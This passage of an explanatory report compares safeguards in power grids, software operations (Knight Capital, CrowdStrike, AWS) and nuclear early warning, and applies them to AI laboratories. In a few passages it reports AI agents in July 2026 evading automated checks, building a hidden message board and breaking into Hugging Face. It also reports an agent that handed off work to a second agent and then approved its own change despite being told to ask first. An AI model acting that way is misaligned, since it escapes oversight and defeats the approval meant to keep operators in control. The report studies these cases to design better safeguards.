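Small disturbances also test protection settings, because lightning, falling branches and broken equipment frequently trip lines. An unexpected disconnection on an ordinary day can reveal a bad setting before a larger disturbance does. In Spain, generators and customers had often disconnected because of high voltage before April 2025, and EPRI describes these events as symptoms of a systemic problem with voltage control. The European panel now recommends a routine check after every unexpected generator trip. Because several attempts to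 restart parts of the Spanish grid failed, it also recommends realistic tests, at least every three years, of the power stations that would restart a dead grid.

AI laboratories have no equation that predicts what an agent will do after it gains internet access, so they cannot calculate whether a safeguard will act in time. They could still test their safeguards, as grid operators test protection settings. A laboratory could stage a harmless breach, such as having a test agent contact a forbidden address, and measure how quickly the automatic pause takes effect. It could also investigate every unexplained alert the way grid operators investigate a generator trip. Doing so might have exposed the agents' message board at OpenAI weeks before the break-in at Hugging Face.

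These tests would be less reliable than those on a grid, because a short circuit does not try to avoid a relay, whereas the agents in July 2026 evaded automated checks. A safeguard that had caught a hundred staged breaches could still miss a real one.

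## Incident command and automated rollback in software operations

Companies that run large online services can install new software, including faulty versions, on machines around the world within minutes. To limit the damage from a faulty version, they put one person in charge of the response and build tools for rollback, which means returning software to an earlier version or configuration. Google described both methods in its books on site reliability engineering, the work of keeping such services running. According to Google's *Canarying Releases*, new software and settings trigger most of the company's incidents, so undoing the latest change often helps.

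### One person in command

Firefighters created the Incident Command System in 1968 to manage wildfires, and software companies later adapted it. Google's *Managing Incidents* divides the work into four roles:

- The incident commander follows the overall situation, assigns the work and holds every role that nobody else has taken.
- The operations lead and their team repair the system, and nobody else may change it.
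- The communications lead sends regular updates to staff and others affected.
- The planning lead arranges handovers and records temporary changes so that staff can reverse them later.

The rule about who may change the system prevents well-meant interference. In an invented example from the same chapter, an engineer installs a quick fix without telling the colleague in charge, and the remaining servers restart and fail.

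Staff declare an incident if they need a second team, customers can see the problem, or an hour of concentrated analysis has not solved it. The person who declares it usually takes command at once, so nobody has to convene a committee. *Adventures in SRE-land* (Newson, 2017) describes commanding a first incident at Google, during which a colleague took over external communications in less than seven minutes.

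According to *Incident Commander* by PagerDuty, which sells software for alerting on-call staff, the company's incident commander outranks everyone on the call, including executives. Even an intern can hold the role after training. The commander proposes a plan, asks only for strong objections and then proceeds. If an executive starts giving orders, the commander asks whether the executive wants to take command. An executive who declines has to stop interrupting or leave the call.

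PagerDuty also tells commanders that a wrong decision is better than none. This is good advice when staff can reverse a mistake within minutes, but it would be dangerous for an action that nobody can undo.

Executives can slow a response without giving orders. Great Circle's *How senior leaders disrupt incidents by showing up* (2026) describes a vice-president asking a reasonable question in the main incident channel. An engineer who was about to try a promising fix hesitates, wondering whether the question signals a new priority. A private message to the commander would have avoided this. Executives may still have a role when several incidents compete for the same experts. Great Circle's *Area Command* (2026) describes a senior commander who decides which incident comes first and refers the choice to executives when necessary.

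### Restoring service before finding the cause

Google's responders try to stop the harm first and look for the cause afterwards. Google's *Incident Response* describes an outage they could not stop quickly because they had no tool for a fast rollback. Customers in Europe could not create new clusters on a Google service that runs their software. The engineer on duty received an alert at 6:41 and declared an incident at 7:06. By 9:56 the team had traced the trouble to a corrupt software image, a packaged copy of a program. They then spent two hours on tailored repairs, and the errors stopped at 12:11, after 6 hours and 40 minutes of failures. Google concluded that returning all images to a known good version would have ended the outage by about 10:00. The responders would have needed only a rough idea of where the fault was to do this.

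Stopping the symptoms can also give false reassurance. On 22 May 2017, an engineer at Google paused a software release for its home speakers after noticing that they were requesting data far too often. The team raised the limit on requests and resumed the release without finding the cause. The release reached every speaker on Saturday 3 June, and users lost half their requests that weekend. Google later judged that the team should have kept the release on hold. OpenAI made a similar mistake in July 2026, when it rebuilt the overloaded package server and restarted its evaluations with the same models.

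For known failures, responders follow a runbook, a set of written steps. Runbooks save time, but they cover only failures that somebody has foreseen. On 6 October 2017 the clocks on PagerDuty's internal time servers began to drift. The engineer on duty completed the runbook, but the fault remained. The team tried other remedies until a configuration change worked the next morning. The incident lasted more than ten hours, although customers noticed little.

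In *The Ironies of A^2 I^2*, a talk to software engineers in late 2025, Reed points out that companies put people on call for their expertise and then tell them to follow instructions. Someone who has only followed runbooks will have little to fall back on when a problem isn't covered by one, because expert pattern recognition comes from practice. Google therefore rehearses with controlled emergencies, and PagerDuty deliberately causes faults in its own systems every Friday.

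### How a staged release works

A staged release limits a fault before anyone has to respond to it. Engineers call the first stage a canary, after the birds that miners once used to detect gas. The procedure has four steps:

1. Install the new version on a small share of machines, the canary group. The other machines keep the old version and serve as the control group.
2. Send live traffic to both groups for a set time and count the failures in each.
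3. If the canary group's failure rate exceeds the control group's by more than a set margin, return the canary machines to the old version and alert a person.
4. Otherwise install the new version on a larger share and repeat, until every machine has it.

In an example from Google, the new version fails 20% of requests. With 5% of traffic going to the canary group, which runs the new version, the service as a whole fails an extra 0.05 × 20% = 1% of requests. An alarm based only on the total failure rate could miss this, so the software has to count failures separately for the canary group and the group running the old version. Both groups also need to run at the same time, because people use a service differently on a Monday and a Sunday.

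### Detection time and false trips

Suppose a service receives 200 requests per second and normally fails 1% of them. A faulty new version fails 2%. The canary group gets 5% of the traffic, or 10 requests per second, and the software reverts the release if more than 1.5% of those requests fail. The measured rate varies by chance, with a standard error of

√(p(1 − p)/n)

where p is the true failure rate and n the number of canary requests. The control group is 19 times as large, so the example treats its rate as exactly 1%.

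| Length of test | Canary requests | False trip (good version reverted) | Missed trip (faulty version passes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 600 | 8% | 24% |
| 5 minutes | 3,000 | 0.4% | 3% |
| 10 minutes | 6,000 | 0.01% | 0.2% |

Random error in a measured failure rate shrinks with the square root of the number of requests, so detecting a fault half as large takes about four times as long. Severe faults are much easier to catch. A version that fails 20% of requests produces about 20 failures in its first 100 requests, while a good version produces about one. Software that reverts the release at six failures would catch the severe fault within ten seconds and would wrongly revert fewer than one good release in 1,000. An operator can therefore use a quick test for severe faults and a slower one for subtle faults.

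A larger canary group shortens the test. With half of the traffic, it would collect 3,000 requests in 30 seconds instead of five minutes. The same number of requests would be at risk before the decision, but if rollback then took a minute, the faulty version would receive another 6,000 requests instead of another 600.

Each additional measure makes it more likely that the software will revert a good release. If it checks twelve independent measures and each gives a false alarm in 0.4% of good releases, it will revert about 5% of them. Google suggests using no more than about a dozen measures, and warns that staff may ignore or disable a test that often gives false alarms. The comparison can also fail when both groups share a database, because a faulty canary may slow it for both and make them look equally bad. Google therefore recommends also checking measures against fixed limits.

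The navigation company Waze estimates that canary releases can prevent a quarter of its incidents, according to Google Cloud. That is useful, but most incidents still require other defences.

### Knight Capital, 1 August 2012

Knight Capital, which handled about 10% of trading in US shares, had written new code for a New York Stock Exchange programme that began on 1 August. The code reused a flag, a yes-or-no marker on an order, that had once switched on an old function called Power Peg. From 27 July, staff installed the new code in stages, but a technician missed one of the eight servers, which still had Power Peg on it, and no one checked the work. Power Peg no longer stopped when it had filled a customer's order, because in 2005 Knight had moved the function that counted how much of the order was filled and had not retested Power Peg.

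The SEC's *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013) gives the sequence.

| New York time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 08:01 | Knight's system began sending staff e-mails that mentioned a Power Peg error; it sent 97 before the market opened, and nobody acted on them |
| 09:30 | The market opened, and the eighth server began sending orders without limit |
| During the next 45 minutes | Staff removed the new code from the other seven servers, which then began running Power Peg too |
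| About 10:15 | Knight stopped the orders |

By then Knight had turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades. It lost more than $460 million, or over $10 million a minute of trading.

The rollback failed because staff restored the old code while orders with the reused flag were still arriving. The old code had been harmless before that day only because no order activated it. Installing the new code in stages gave little protection because the servers had no real orders of this type to process until the programme started.

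Disconnecting from the market would have stopped the losses without a diagnosis, but the SEC found that Knight had given its technicians no clear guidance on when to do that. Knight also had no automatic stop. The account that collected the unwanted shares had a $2 million limit, but nothing happened when the account exceeded it. Knight ended up with unwanted positions of about $6.65 billion, built up at an average of nearly $2.5 million per second. At that rate, it passed the limit within a second. The account also held shares from other sources, so Knight might have needed a higher limit to avoid unnecessary stops, but even a $200 million limit would have stopped the trading in under 90 seconds. Knight paid $12 million to settle the charges (SEC, 2013).

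### CrowdStrike, 19 July 2024

CrowdStrike's security software runs deep inside Windows, where an error can crash the whole computer. The company often sends it small files that describe new kinds of attack. The times in this section come from CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) and *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024).

| Time (UTC) | What happened |
|---|---|
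| 28 February | CrowdStrike released software that supplied 20 inputs to a detection function defined with 21 |
| 5 March to 24 April | It sent out four files that used the function; they worked because none examined the 21st input |
| 19 July, 04:09 | It sent out a file that did examine the 21st input, and computers began to crash |
| 19 July, 05:27 | It withdrew the file, after 78 minutes |
| 30 July, 00:00 | About 99% of the usual number of Windows machines were back online |

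*The worst IT catastrophe ever* (Doan and Day, 2024) reports that the file affected 8.5 million devices, less than 1% of Windows machines. Airlines cancelled 3,000 flights and delayed 11,800, according to PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Grill CrowdStrike on IT Outage and Cybersecurity Gaps*.

Withdrawing the file protected computers that had not yet received it, but did not repair the others. CrowdStrike's software loads early when a computer starts, so an affected machine could crash again before it downloaded the correction. Stanford University IT's *CrowdStrike Outage Affecting Windows Computers Worldwide* advised users that they might have to restart as many as 15 to 20 times. If that failed, a technician had to start the machine in a special mode and delete the file. Microsoft released a tool that automated the repair, but somebody still had to start each computer with it.

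CrowdStrike already released new versions of its main software in stages, but it sent these small files to everyone at once to counter new threats quickly. Testing the faulty file on a thousand machines for a few minutes would almost certainly have exposed the problem, because crashes are easy to detect. The company now sends the files to successively larger groups and lets customers choose when to accept them. This limits how many machines a bad file can crash, although those that crash may still need repair by hand.

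### Amazon Web Services, October 2025

Amazon Web Services (AWS) rents computing power to other companies. On the night of 19 October 2025, AWS's own automation disabled a database in northern Virginia that many of its other services depended on. SiliconANGLE's *Hours-long AWS outage takes numerous services offline* (2025) lists ChatGPT, Snapchat and the payment service Venmo among the services that users lost access to.

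The fault was in the software that maintains the database's entries in DNS, the internet's address directory. One program writes lists of addresses, and three copies of another program install them independently, so that the work continues if one fails. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* explains how two of the copies interfered with each other. The first checked that its list was newer than the one in use, but was then delayed. Meanwhile, the second installed a newer list and began deleting old ones. The first copy then installed its outdated list over the new one, and the second deleted that list as obsolete. This left the database's entry with no addresses, and the automation could not repair it.

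| Pacific time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 19 October, 23:48 | The database's addresses disappeared, and new connections failed |
| 20 October, 00:38 | Engineers traced the outage to DNS |
| 02:25 | They restored the addresses, but the system that starts new virtual servers became overloaded |
| 04:14 | They limited its incoming work and began restarting parts of it |
| 06:52 | Monitoring detected that automatic health checks were failing for working equipment |
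| 09:36 | Engineers switched off the automatic response to those checks |
| 14:20 | The last of the main services recovered |

Engineers restored the correct addresses in 2 hours 37 minutes, but the disruption lasted 14 hours 32 minutes because some systems that depended on them did not recover right away. During the database failure, the system that starts virtual servers had lost its time-limited claims on the physical machines. It then tried to renew them all at once, but they expired before it could finish. AWS had no established procedure for this.

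The health checks added a second problem by testing new servers before their network settings had arrived and removing working equipment from service. Like relays on a power grid, they were a sensible local protection that left less capacity for everyone else. AWS plans to limit how much capacity they can remove. It also disabled the faulty DNS automation worldwide until it could fix the error, but it cannot do without such automation permanently because the database has hundreds of thousands of DNS records that need frequent updates.

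Automatic safeguards have caused similar trouble in aviation. *When AI Agents Misbehave and Fail to Coordinate* (Woods, 2025) presents a study of 18 incidents and accidents in which these safeguards sometimes misled crews or spread a failure to other systems. Crews played a central part in recovery by changing which automation was active, much as Amazon's engineers did at 09:36. The study examined only incidents and accidents, so it cannot show how often the same safeguards prevented them.

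### AI agents that repair outages

Companies have begun to use AI agents during outages, with mixed results. Reed describes engineers who asked an AI to copy one feature from an old program into a replacement that lacked it. They deployed the code, and it caused a second incident. In another case, an engineer told an agent to ask before making a change. The agent passed the work to a second agent and then approved the change itself. Reed warns that relying too heavily on AI can double recovery times. He collected the cases from other engineers, so they show what can go wrong but not how often.

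The case for using AI to diagnose faults is stronger. AI sped up Hugging Face's analysis of the July 2026 attack, and a mistaken diagnosis does little harm if a person checks it before acting. Letting an AI act on its diagnosis without approval is riskier, as the cyber defence simulation described earlier suggests.

Staged releases can limit the harm from an agent's repairs, as they do for repairs made by people. Dauginis and Chen, in *Deployment Confidence in Era of AI Coding*, recommend them as AI writes more code. Their company, CloudKitchens, already stages over 80% of its service releases with canaries. During an outage, though, a five-minute test of each attempted repair may feel too slow. An agent permitted only to restore a tested earlier version could act at once and would have less opportunity to create a new fault.

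### When can an operator undo an AI incident?

Rollback needs a known good earlier state. A company that runs an AI model on its own servers can keep the previous version ready and release a new one in stages. It may still struggle to tell which version is good, because serious misbehaviour can be rare. In the example above, the canary group received 10 requests per second. A model that did something dangerous once in a million requests would do so in that group about once every 28 hours, so it would almost always pass a ten-minute test. Even when the behaviour did occur, it would count as a failure only if the software detected it.

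Rollback also requires one operator to control every copy of the software. AWS could disable its DNS automation everywhere because it owned the machines, whereas CrowdStrike depended on its customers to repair theirs. A developer that has published a model's weights cannot withdraw copies that others have downloaded.

Finally, the effects have to be reversible. Knight could replace its code but still owned billions of dollars' worth of shares. Returning an AI agent to an earlier version likewise changes only what it does next. Operators can make some of its actions reversible, for example by holding payments and messages for ten minutes before sending them.

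## Nuclear early warning and the decision to launch within minutes

Nobody can recall a ballistic missile after launch. The United States nevertheless keeps land-based missiles ready to fire within minutes of detecting an attack, before the attacking missiles land. Only the president can order a launch, and the warning system has to establish whether an attack is real while the president still has time to decide.

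### From detection to order

Satellites detect the heat of a missile's motor shortly after launch. Ground radars then detect the missile itself, within minutes if it came from a submarine and several minutes later if it came from Russian territory. US procedures require both kinds of evidence, because a fault or natural event that triggers a false alarm in a heat sensor is unlikely to trigger one in a radar as well. NORAD, the joint US and Canadian command, judges whether North America is under threat.

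Two US senators, Hart and Goldwater (1980), in *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, described three levels of conference call:

- A missile display conference connects the duty officers at four command posts, who compare their data.
- A threat assessment conference adds senior people, such as the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, and starts precautions such as preparing aircraft to escape.
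- A missile attack conference adds the president. By October 1980, nobody had convened one except in exercises.

A threat assessment conference meets far faster than COBR. In March 1980, when Soviet test missiles seemed to be heading towards North America, William Odom, an aide to the national security adviser Zbigniew Brzezinski, joined the conference call within a minute of its start. The call ended five minutes later, after the missiles had landed in Soviet territory. *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning* (Odom, 1980) records these times.

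Published estimates of the other steps come from the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2021), The Defense Post's *How to Increase Nuclear Crisis Stability* (2023), the defence website War on the Rocks, the non-profit group NTI and the arms control researcher Jeffrey Lewis, in *Is Launch Under Attack Feasible?*

| Step | Minutes | Source of estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Flight from Russia | About 30 | Congressional Research Service |
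| Flight from a submarine closer to the US | About 15 | Congressional Research Service |
| Shortest warning of a submarine attack | 5 to 10 | The Defense Post |
| Launch process, land-based missile | 2, or at least 5 | NTI; War on the Rocks |
| Launch process, submarine missile | 12 | NTI |
| President's time to decide | Under 10, or 2 to 3 at best | Congressional Research Service; Lewis |

The estimates of the president's time differ partly because nobody knows how long the earlier steps would take. In a false alarm in November 1979, NORAD took eight minutes to conclude that an attack was under way. A 1975 study by the research institute RAND found that US missiles would reach high altitude about seven minutes after a presidential decision. With a 30-minute flight, that leaves

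30 − 8 − 7 = 15 minutes

for staff to reach the president, explain the options and get a decision. With a 15-minute flight, it leaves nothing. Gronlund and Wright (1992), in *Depressed trajectory SLBMs*, calculated that submarine missiles on unusually low paths could arrive in about the time it takes to launch land-based ones.

Jimmy Carter tried the procedure on 6 October 1977, in what was probably the first such exercise to include a president. The National Security Archive (2024), a research institute that publishes declassified documents, quotes an official who remembered more than 20 people on the line. Carter asked how he could take advice from people he did not know. He also found the handbook of attack options too complicated, because its writers had spent years guessing what a president would need. Staff simplified the handbook and limited the number of participants. The exercise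 simulated an attack by land-based missiles because a submarine attack would have left only minutes for discussion.

### Launch on warning

Launch on warning means firing missiles after sensors detect an attack but before the first warhead lands. Officials also call it launch under attack, although some commanders have used that term only for a launch that waits for confirmation. According to the National Security Archive (2019), the option entered US war plans in the late 1970s. Ronald Reagan later directed that the United States not rely on it irrevocably, but leave Soviet planners uncertain whether it would be used.

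The argument for launching within minutes starts with the missile silos, which are in known places and cannot move. An attacker who expected to destroy the missiles inside might be tempted to strike first. If the missiles could be launched in time, the attacker might hit empty silos and still suffer retaliation. Harold Brown, later Carter's defence secretary, argued in 1970 that this prospect would make an attack on the silos risky and unattractive.

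Critics have doubted the warning itself since the 1950s. A 1960 study for the National Security Council pointed out that bombers sent up on a false alarm could come back, but missiles could not. Odom argued in 1979 that the sensors were not good enough to establish that an attack was under way. He also saw little purpose in striking the planned targets, since many of the Soviet silos would already be empty. Robert McNamara, defence secretary in the 1960s, reportedly said he would rather have 10,000 missiles, so that enough would survive an attack, than launch on warning.

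McNamara's remark suggests another way to satisfy the inequality at the start of this report. Shortening the decision is difficult, but making the forces harder to destroy lengthens the time available. Submarines on patrol already provide much of that extra time, because an attacker cannot easily find them. A president who waited might lose hundreds of land-based missiles but could still retaliate. *Presidential Decision Time Regarding Nuclear Weapons Employment* (Chambers, Warden and colleagues, 2019), a study requested by Congress, found that the pressure to launch would be high only in a massive attack that seemed likely to succeed. It describes such an attack as extremely unlikely.

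Chambers and colleagues still recommended keeping the option to launch within minutes, because an attacker who has to allow for a rapid launch is less likely to strike. The weak point in the case for waiting is that an attack could kill the president or cut the links to the submarines, and the surviving missiles might then never receive an order. Chambers and colleagues therefore wanted communications more likely to survive an attack, as well as better warning. Some governments have given commanders advance authority to act in that situation.

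### Four false alarms

| Date | What the machines showed | Time available | What exposed the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 October 1979 | One submarine missile about to land off Oregon | 4 to 5 minutes | A second radar saw nothing, and the predicted time of impact passed |
| 9 November 1979 | About 1,400 Soviet missiles | Under 30 minutes | Satellites and radars had detected no launches |
| 3 June 1980 | Changing numbers of Soviet missiles | About 15 minutes or less for the submarine missiles | Direct feeds from the sensors showed nothing |
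| 26 September 1983 | Five US missiles approaching the Soviet Union | Under 30 minutes | One officer doubted the alarm; radars later saw nothing |

The time available is the missiles' approximate flight time, except in the first case, where it is Odom's estimate of the time left when he joined the call. The Oregon radar had mistaken a falling piece of a rocket for a missile. Odom (1979), in *SIOP Changes and Tactical Warning*, called it chilling to hear NORAD repeat that it had high confidence in the system. He could have put Carter on the line instantly, but the data were too uncertain for a confident decision.

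In November 1979, data from a test of software that simulated a Soviet attack somehow passed into NORAD's live warning display. The simulated attack also appeared on screens at the Pentagon and at Strategic Air Command (SAC), which controlled the bombers and land-based missiles. Eight minutes later, NORAD concluded that an attack was under way, according to the National Security Archive. Ten fighters took off, as did the president's airborne command post, without the president. Press reports blamed a technician for loading the wrong tape, but the head of NORAD later acknowledged that nobody could reproduce the exact fault.

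In 1980, NORAD tested its links to the other command posts by constantly sending messages in the format of a real attack warning, with zeros for the number of missiles. At about 2:26 a.m. on 3 June, a faulty chip began replacing some of the zeros with twos. SAC's display showed two submarine-launched missiles and, 18 seconds later, more. Bomber crews started their engines. But NORAD's own screens showed no missiles, and the other posts were receiving different numbers that followed no plausible pattern. Within minutes, all the posts concluded the data were wrong. The fault recurred on 6 June while engineers were trying to reproduce it, and some crews started their engines again.

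In the best-known story from these years, Odom telephoned Brzezinski at three in the morning to report 250 missiles, then called back to say 2,200. A minute before Brzezinski planned to call Carter, Odom called a third time to say that other warning systems had detected nothing. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) places this in November 1979, whereas Kimball (2019) gives 3 June 1980. The June date fits better, because the hour is close to 2:26 and a chip that turned zeros into twos could easily produce 2,200.

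NORAD changed the test messages so that they no longer resembled a warning, and installed a display showing what it was sending to the other posts. SAC told its duty officer that, under most conditions, NORAD's data should be compared with the direct sensor feeds before crews were alerted. According to GAO, Congress's audit office, the chip cost 46 cents and all the repairs together cost over $16 million.

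In September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty at a Soviet warning centre when, shortly after midnight, a new satellite system reported a missile launch from the United States, followed by four more. Petrov had to advise his superiors within minutes, before ground radars could detect any missiles coming over the horizon. He reported a false alarm. He later said he had expected a real first strike to involve far more than five missiles and did not fully trust the new system. The radars then detected nothing. Investigators concluded that sunlight reflecting off high clouds had triggered the satellite's sensors.

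Petrov could not order a launch, and nobody knows what his superiors would have done with a different report. The timing was dangerous, though, because Soviet forces had shot down a South Korean airliner less than four weeks earlier, killing all 269 people on board.

### How much one alarm proves

An alarm from a very accurate sensor can still be almost certainly false if attacks are rare enough. Let p be the probability of an attack before the alarm, d the probability that the sensor detects a real attack, and f the probability that it gives an alarm when there is none. Then

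P(attack | alarm) = pd / (pd + (1 − p)f)

Suppose p is 1 in 100,000, d is 0.99 and f is 0.001. These numbers are only an illustration, since nobody has measured the first two. One alarm gives

0.0000099 / (0.0000099 + 0.00099999) = 0.0098

or about a 1% chance of attack. In 10 million such situations, there would be about 100 attacks, of which the sensor would detect 99, and about 10,000 false alarms.

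A second sensor helps greatly if its errors are independent of the first one's. Each alarm multiplies the odds of an attack by d/f, or 990. One alarm raises them from 1 in 100,000 to about 0.0099 to 1, and a second raises them to 9.8 to 1, a probability of about 91%. If the second sensor detects 99% of real attacks but stays silent after the first alarm, the probability of an attack falls back to about 1 in 10,000.

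The gain disappears quickly if one fault can trigger both alarms. The next table keeps each sensor's total false-alarm rate at 0.001 but varies the share that comes from a fault affecting both sensors.

| Share of each sensor's false alarms that come from a common fault | Chance of attack after two alarms |
|---|---|
| None | 91% |
| 1% | 47% |
| 10% | 9% |
| All | 1% |

In November 1979, three command posts saw the same false attack, but their agreement did not confirm it because all three got their data from one computer system. The faulty chip of June 1980 was easier to catch because it sent each post different numbers. If it had sent every post the same plausible data, the direct sensor feeds would have been the only good evidence that the alarm was false. An intruder could try to create that situation by hacking the system, a risk Chambers and colleagues also raise.

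The result also depends on the starting probability. If a crisis raises it to 1 in 1,000, a single alarm implies a 50% chance of attack. Officers are right to take an alarm more seriously in a crisis, but this also makes a false alarm more dangerous. Attack assessments take into account the international situation, which in September 1983 would have counted against Petrov's conclusion that the alarm was false.

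### Good judgement or good luck?

Hart and Goldwater concluded that the system had worked in June 1980, because people caught the machine error before anyone took an irreversible step. Starting the bombers' engines was a sensible precaution that crews could easily undo. Chambers and colleagues add that officers have correctly identified every false missile warning before it led to a presidential decision on using nuclear weapons.

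Warning staff also get a lot of practice. In the 18 months to June 1980, they held 3,703 routine conferences and another 147 about possible threats to North America, with a threat conference about every four days. This gives them the regular feedback that Kahneman and Klein consider necessary for skilled intuition, but only about false alarms, because nobody has practised on a real attack. Hart and Goldwater wondered whether the same staff would have recognised a real attack if it had followed a burst of faulty data. Officers who had learned to distrust the system might have dismissed a genuine warning.

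The political scientist Scott Sagan is less reassured by the record. He argues that a false alarm during Soviet missile tests or a severe crisis might have led commanders to launch the bombers or worse. He also argues that by blaming a cheap chip or a wrong tape, officials avoided examining faults in their design of the system. GAO auditors told Congress in 1985 that forces had come "uncomfortably close to premature reactions" in the earlier incidents.

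Precautions on one side can also alarm the other and start a cascade, with each warning system reacting to the other side's protective measures. After the November alarm, the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev wrote to Carter of a "tremendous danger". Journalists asked what would happen if Soviet officers saw US forces going on alert and responded in kind. An unnamed US defence official would not rule out such a chain reaction and could only hope that Soviet safeguards were as good as American ones.

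Five serious cases, the four threat assessment conferences and Petrov's alarm, are too few to settle the argument. If each had the same probability q of ending in disaster, the chance of surviving all five would be (1 − q)^5, which is still 5% when q is 45%. Five successes therefore cannot rule out a very high risk. Applying the same calculation to the 147 possible threats lowers the limit from 45% to about 2% each, but most of those were probably much easier to dismiss. The evidence is also biased toward successes, because a failure might have left few people to study it.

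People recognised the false alarms of 3 October 1979 and 3 June 1980 because they could check an independent source that should have shown a real attack and showed none. Petrov had no such source when he made his report, so his case better supports the view that luck played a part. Another officer might have trusted the instruments, and a fault that showed 500 missiles instead of five would have removed Petrov's main reason for doubt.

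### Human control and AI

The Soviet Union went furthest towards automating retaliation. Its Perimeter system, developed in the 1980s, could transmit launch orders under conditions such as nuclear explosions and loss of contact with the leadership. The system was semi-automatic because it still relied on a few officers in a bunker.

In 2022 the United States, Britain and France committed to keeping human control over all actions critical to "informing and executing" decisions on nuclear weapons. In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that people should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Russia was party to neither statement. Both are political promises that other countries cannot easily verify. The second covers only the decision to use the weapons, so a government could honour it while letting an AI system choose which warnings the leader saw.

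New START, the last treaty limiting US and Russian long-range nuclear forces, expired in February 2026. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026), members of Congress have since debated less formal measures, which include crisis hotlines and advance notice of missile launches. Advance notice could explain an alarm like the one in March 1980 before anyone had to interpret it.

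The United States is also replacing much of its command and warning network, which has 250 separate systems by some estimates, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026). AI could sort the many harmless detections and combine reports from satellites, radars and intelligence faster than people can. In October 2024 General Anthony Cotton, then head of US Strategic Command, supported using AI to help commanders decide but said it must never decide for them. Chambers and colleagues had already described work on a visual display for the president, who might otherwise have to rely on voices on a conference call.

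Faster analysis could give the president several more minutes to decide, but a model for judging attacks would be hard to test. Developers have thousands of harmless detections to train it on but no real nuclear attacks, so they would have to simulate the attacks. They might be able to measure the model's false alarm rate, but the accuracy of their estimate of its detection rate would depend on how realistic the simulations were.

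Combining the sensors in one model could also destroy their independence. If the model misread an unfamiliar event, every command post might receive the same confident but mistaken assessment, as in November 1979. A president with two or three minutes would have little basis to overrule it, and human control could become the formality that Hill and Gerras describe. One safeguard is to keep sending the satellite and radar data to the command posts without passing it through the model, so that officers can make the comparison that exposed the faulty chip.

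## Standing authority for responders when leaders cannot be reached

Since the 1950s, US presidents have prepared for an attack that cuts them off from their forces by giving commanders pre-delegated authority. Someone with this authority can act without a meeting but, unlike an automatic circuit breaker, can also refuse to act if something looks wrong.

### The parts of a delegation

A workable delegation has six parts. The example in the table is invented.

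| Part | What it settles | Example: duty officer at an AI laboratory |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | When the person may act | An agent has internet access that nobody can explain, and the head of research has not answered for ten minutes |
| Permitted actions | What the person may do | Pause the run and cancel the agent's passwords |
| Limits | What remains forbidden | Touching other companies' systems or deleting logs |
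| Expiry | When the authority ends | When the head of research answers, or after 12 hours |
| Duty to report | Whom to tell, and how soon | The head of research and the security team, within 15 minutes |
| Revocation | Who may withdraw the authority | The head of research, but not the team running the evaluation |

Here, responders may act only when an event has occurred and a superior has not answered. A laboratory could let them order a pause without waiting for an answer, because a pause is easy to undo. Waiting makes more sense before a drastic action.

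US nuclear power regulations give civilian operators this kind of authority. In an emergency, a plant may depart from its licence conditions if the public needs immediate protection and no permitted action would obviously protect people as well. A licensed senior operator can approve the departure without first asking the regulator, but the plant must report it within an hour.

### Eisenhower's advance authorisations

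In April 1956 President Dwight Eisenhower authorised commanders to use nuclear weapons against an air attack under specified conditions. He approved a broader authorisation in May 1957, but it could not take effect until officials had written detailed instructions. He approved the instructions in late 1959, according to the National Security Archive.

The instructions to the head of Strategic Air Command, published by the State Department's Office of the Historian as *Memorandum From JCS to Commander in Chief, SAC*, applied only to a major attack that clearly left no time for the president or a successor to decide. *First Declassification of Eisenhower's Instructions to Commanders Predelegating Nuclear Weapons Use, 1959-1960* (Burr, 2001) lists the instructions' examples of major attacks, which include a submarine launching missiles at the United States and a major assault, nuclear or not,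 on large US forces abroad.

What a commander could do depended on the kind of attack. Bundy (1964), in *Summary of the existing plans for emergency use of nuclear weapons*, explained the rules to President Lyndon Johnson, who had renewed them that March:

| Attack | Did the commander have to try to reach the president? | Permitted targets |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear attack on the US by air or through space | Not if the delay would make it impossible to stop | Military targets in the air |
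| Imminent missile attack from the sea | Not if the delay would make it impossible to stop | Military targets in the air or at sea |
| Nuclear attack on the US that called for retaliation | Yes, by every effort | The Soviet Union |
| Major assault on major US forces at sea or abroad | Yes, by every effort that would not endanger the command | The attacking forces, but not the Soviet Union itself |

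Commanders thus had the most freedom where a mistake would do the least harm to civilians. Bundy traced this to Eisenhower's belief that using nuclear weapons against purely military forces was much less serious.

Other limits applied to every case. *Authorization for the Expenditure of Nuclear Weapons* (Wellerstein, 2020) summarises a February 1957 draft that ruled out using nuclear weapons against minor attacks and allowed no more of them than necessary. Commanders had to report any use to the president immediately. Their authority ended as soon as anyone could reach the president or a successor, and top commanders could not pass it to subordinates without the president's approval.

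Eisenhower worried that a commander might turn a small incident into a large war. At a meeting in December 1958, recorded in the Office of the Historian's *Memorandum of Conference with the President*, he asked whether a commander would destroy targets on land to protect the rest of the fleet if a submarine fired two torpedoes into an aircraft carrier. He also cited the 1937 sinking of the US gunboat *Panay* by Japanese aircraft in China as the kind of incident he did not want to escalate. His advisers replied that each commander would receive separate instructions covering such cases. Eisenhower kept the draft for further study, and later asked a senior defence official to meet the commanders and make sure they all understood the instructions the same way.

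The drafts had more specific faults. James Lay, executive secretary of the National Security Council, reviewed one in September 1958 and pointed out in *Memorandum From Lay to Gray* that it let commanders assume an unidentified attacking submarine or aircraft belonged to the Soviet or Chinese bloc. In a Middle Eastern conflict, the attacker might have belonged to a third country, which could then have brought the United States into a nuclear war with the Soviet Union, by accident or on purpose.

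Treating silence as evidence of an attack was also dangerous. The Office of the Historian's *Memorandum From JCS to Commander in Chief, Atlantic* let the commander assume an attack on the United States only after trying every means of communication and finding that none worked. This was stricter than acting on one broken line, but it still treated lost contact as proof of an attack. The commander also had to tell bomber crews that they might be recalled before reaching their targets, so part of the response could still be undone.

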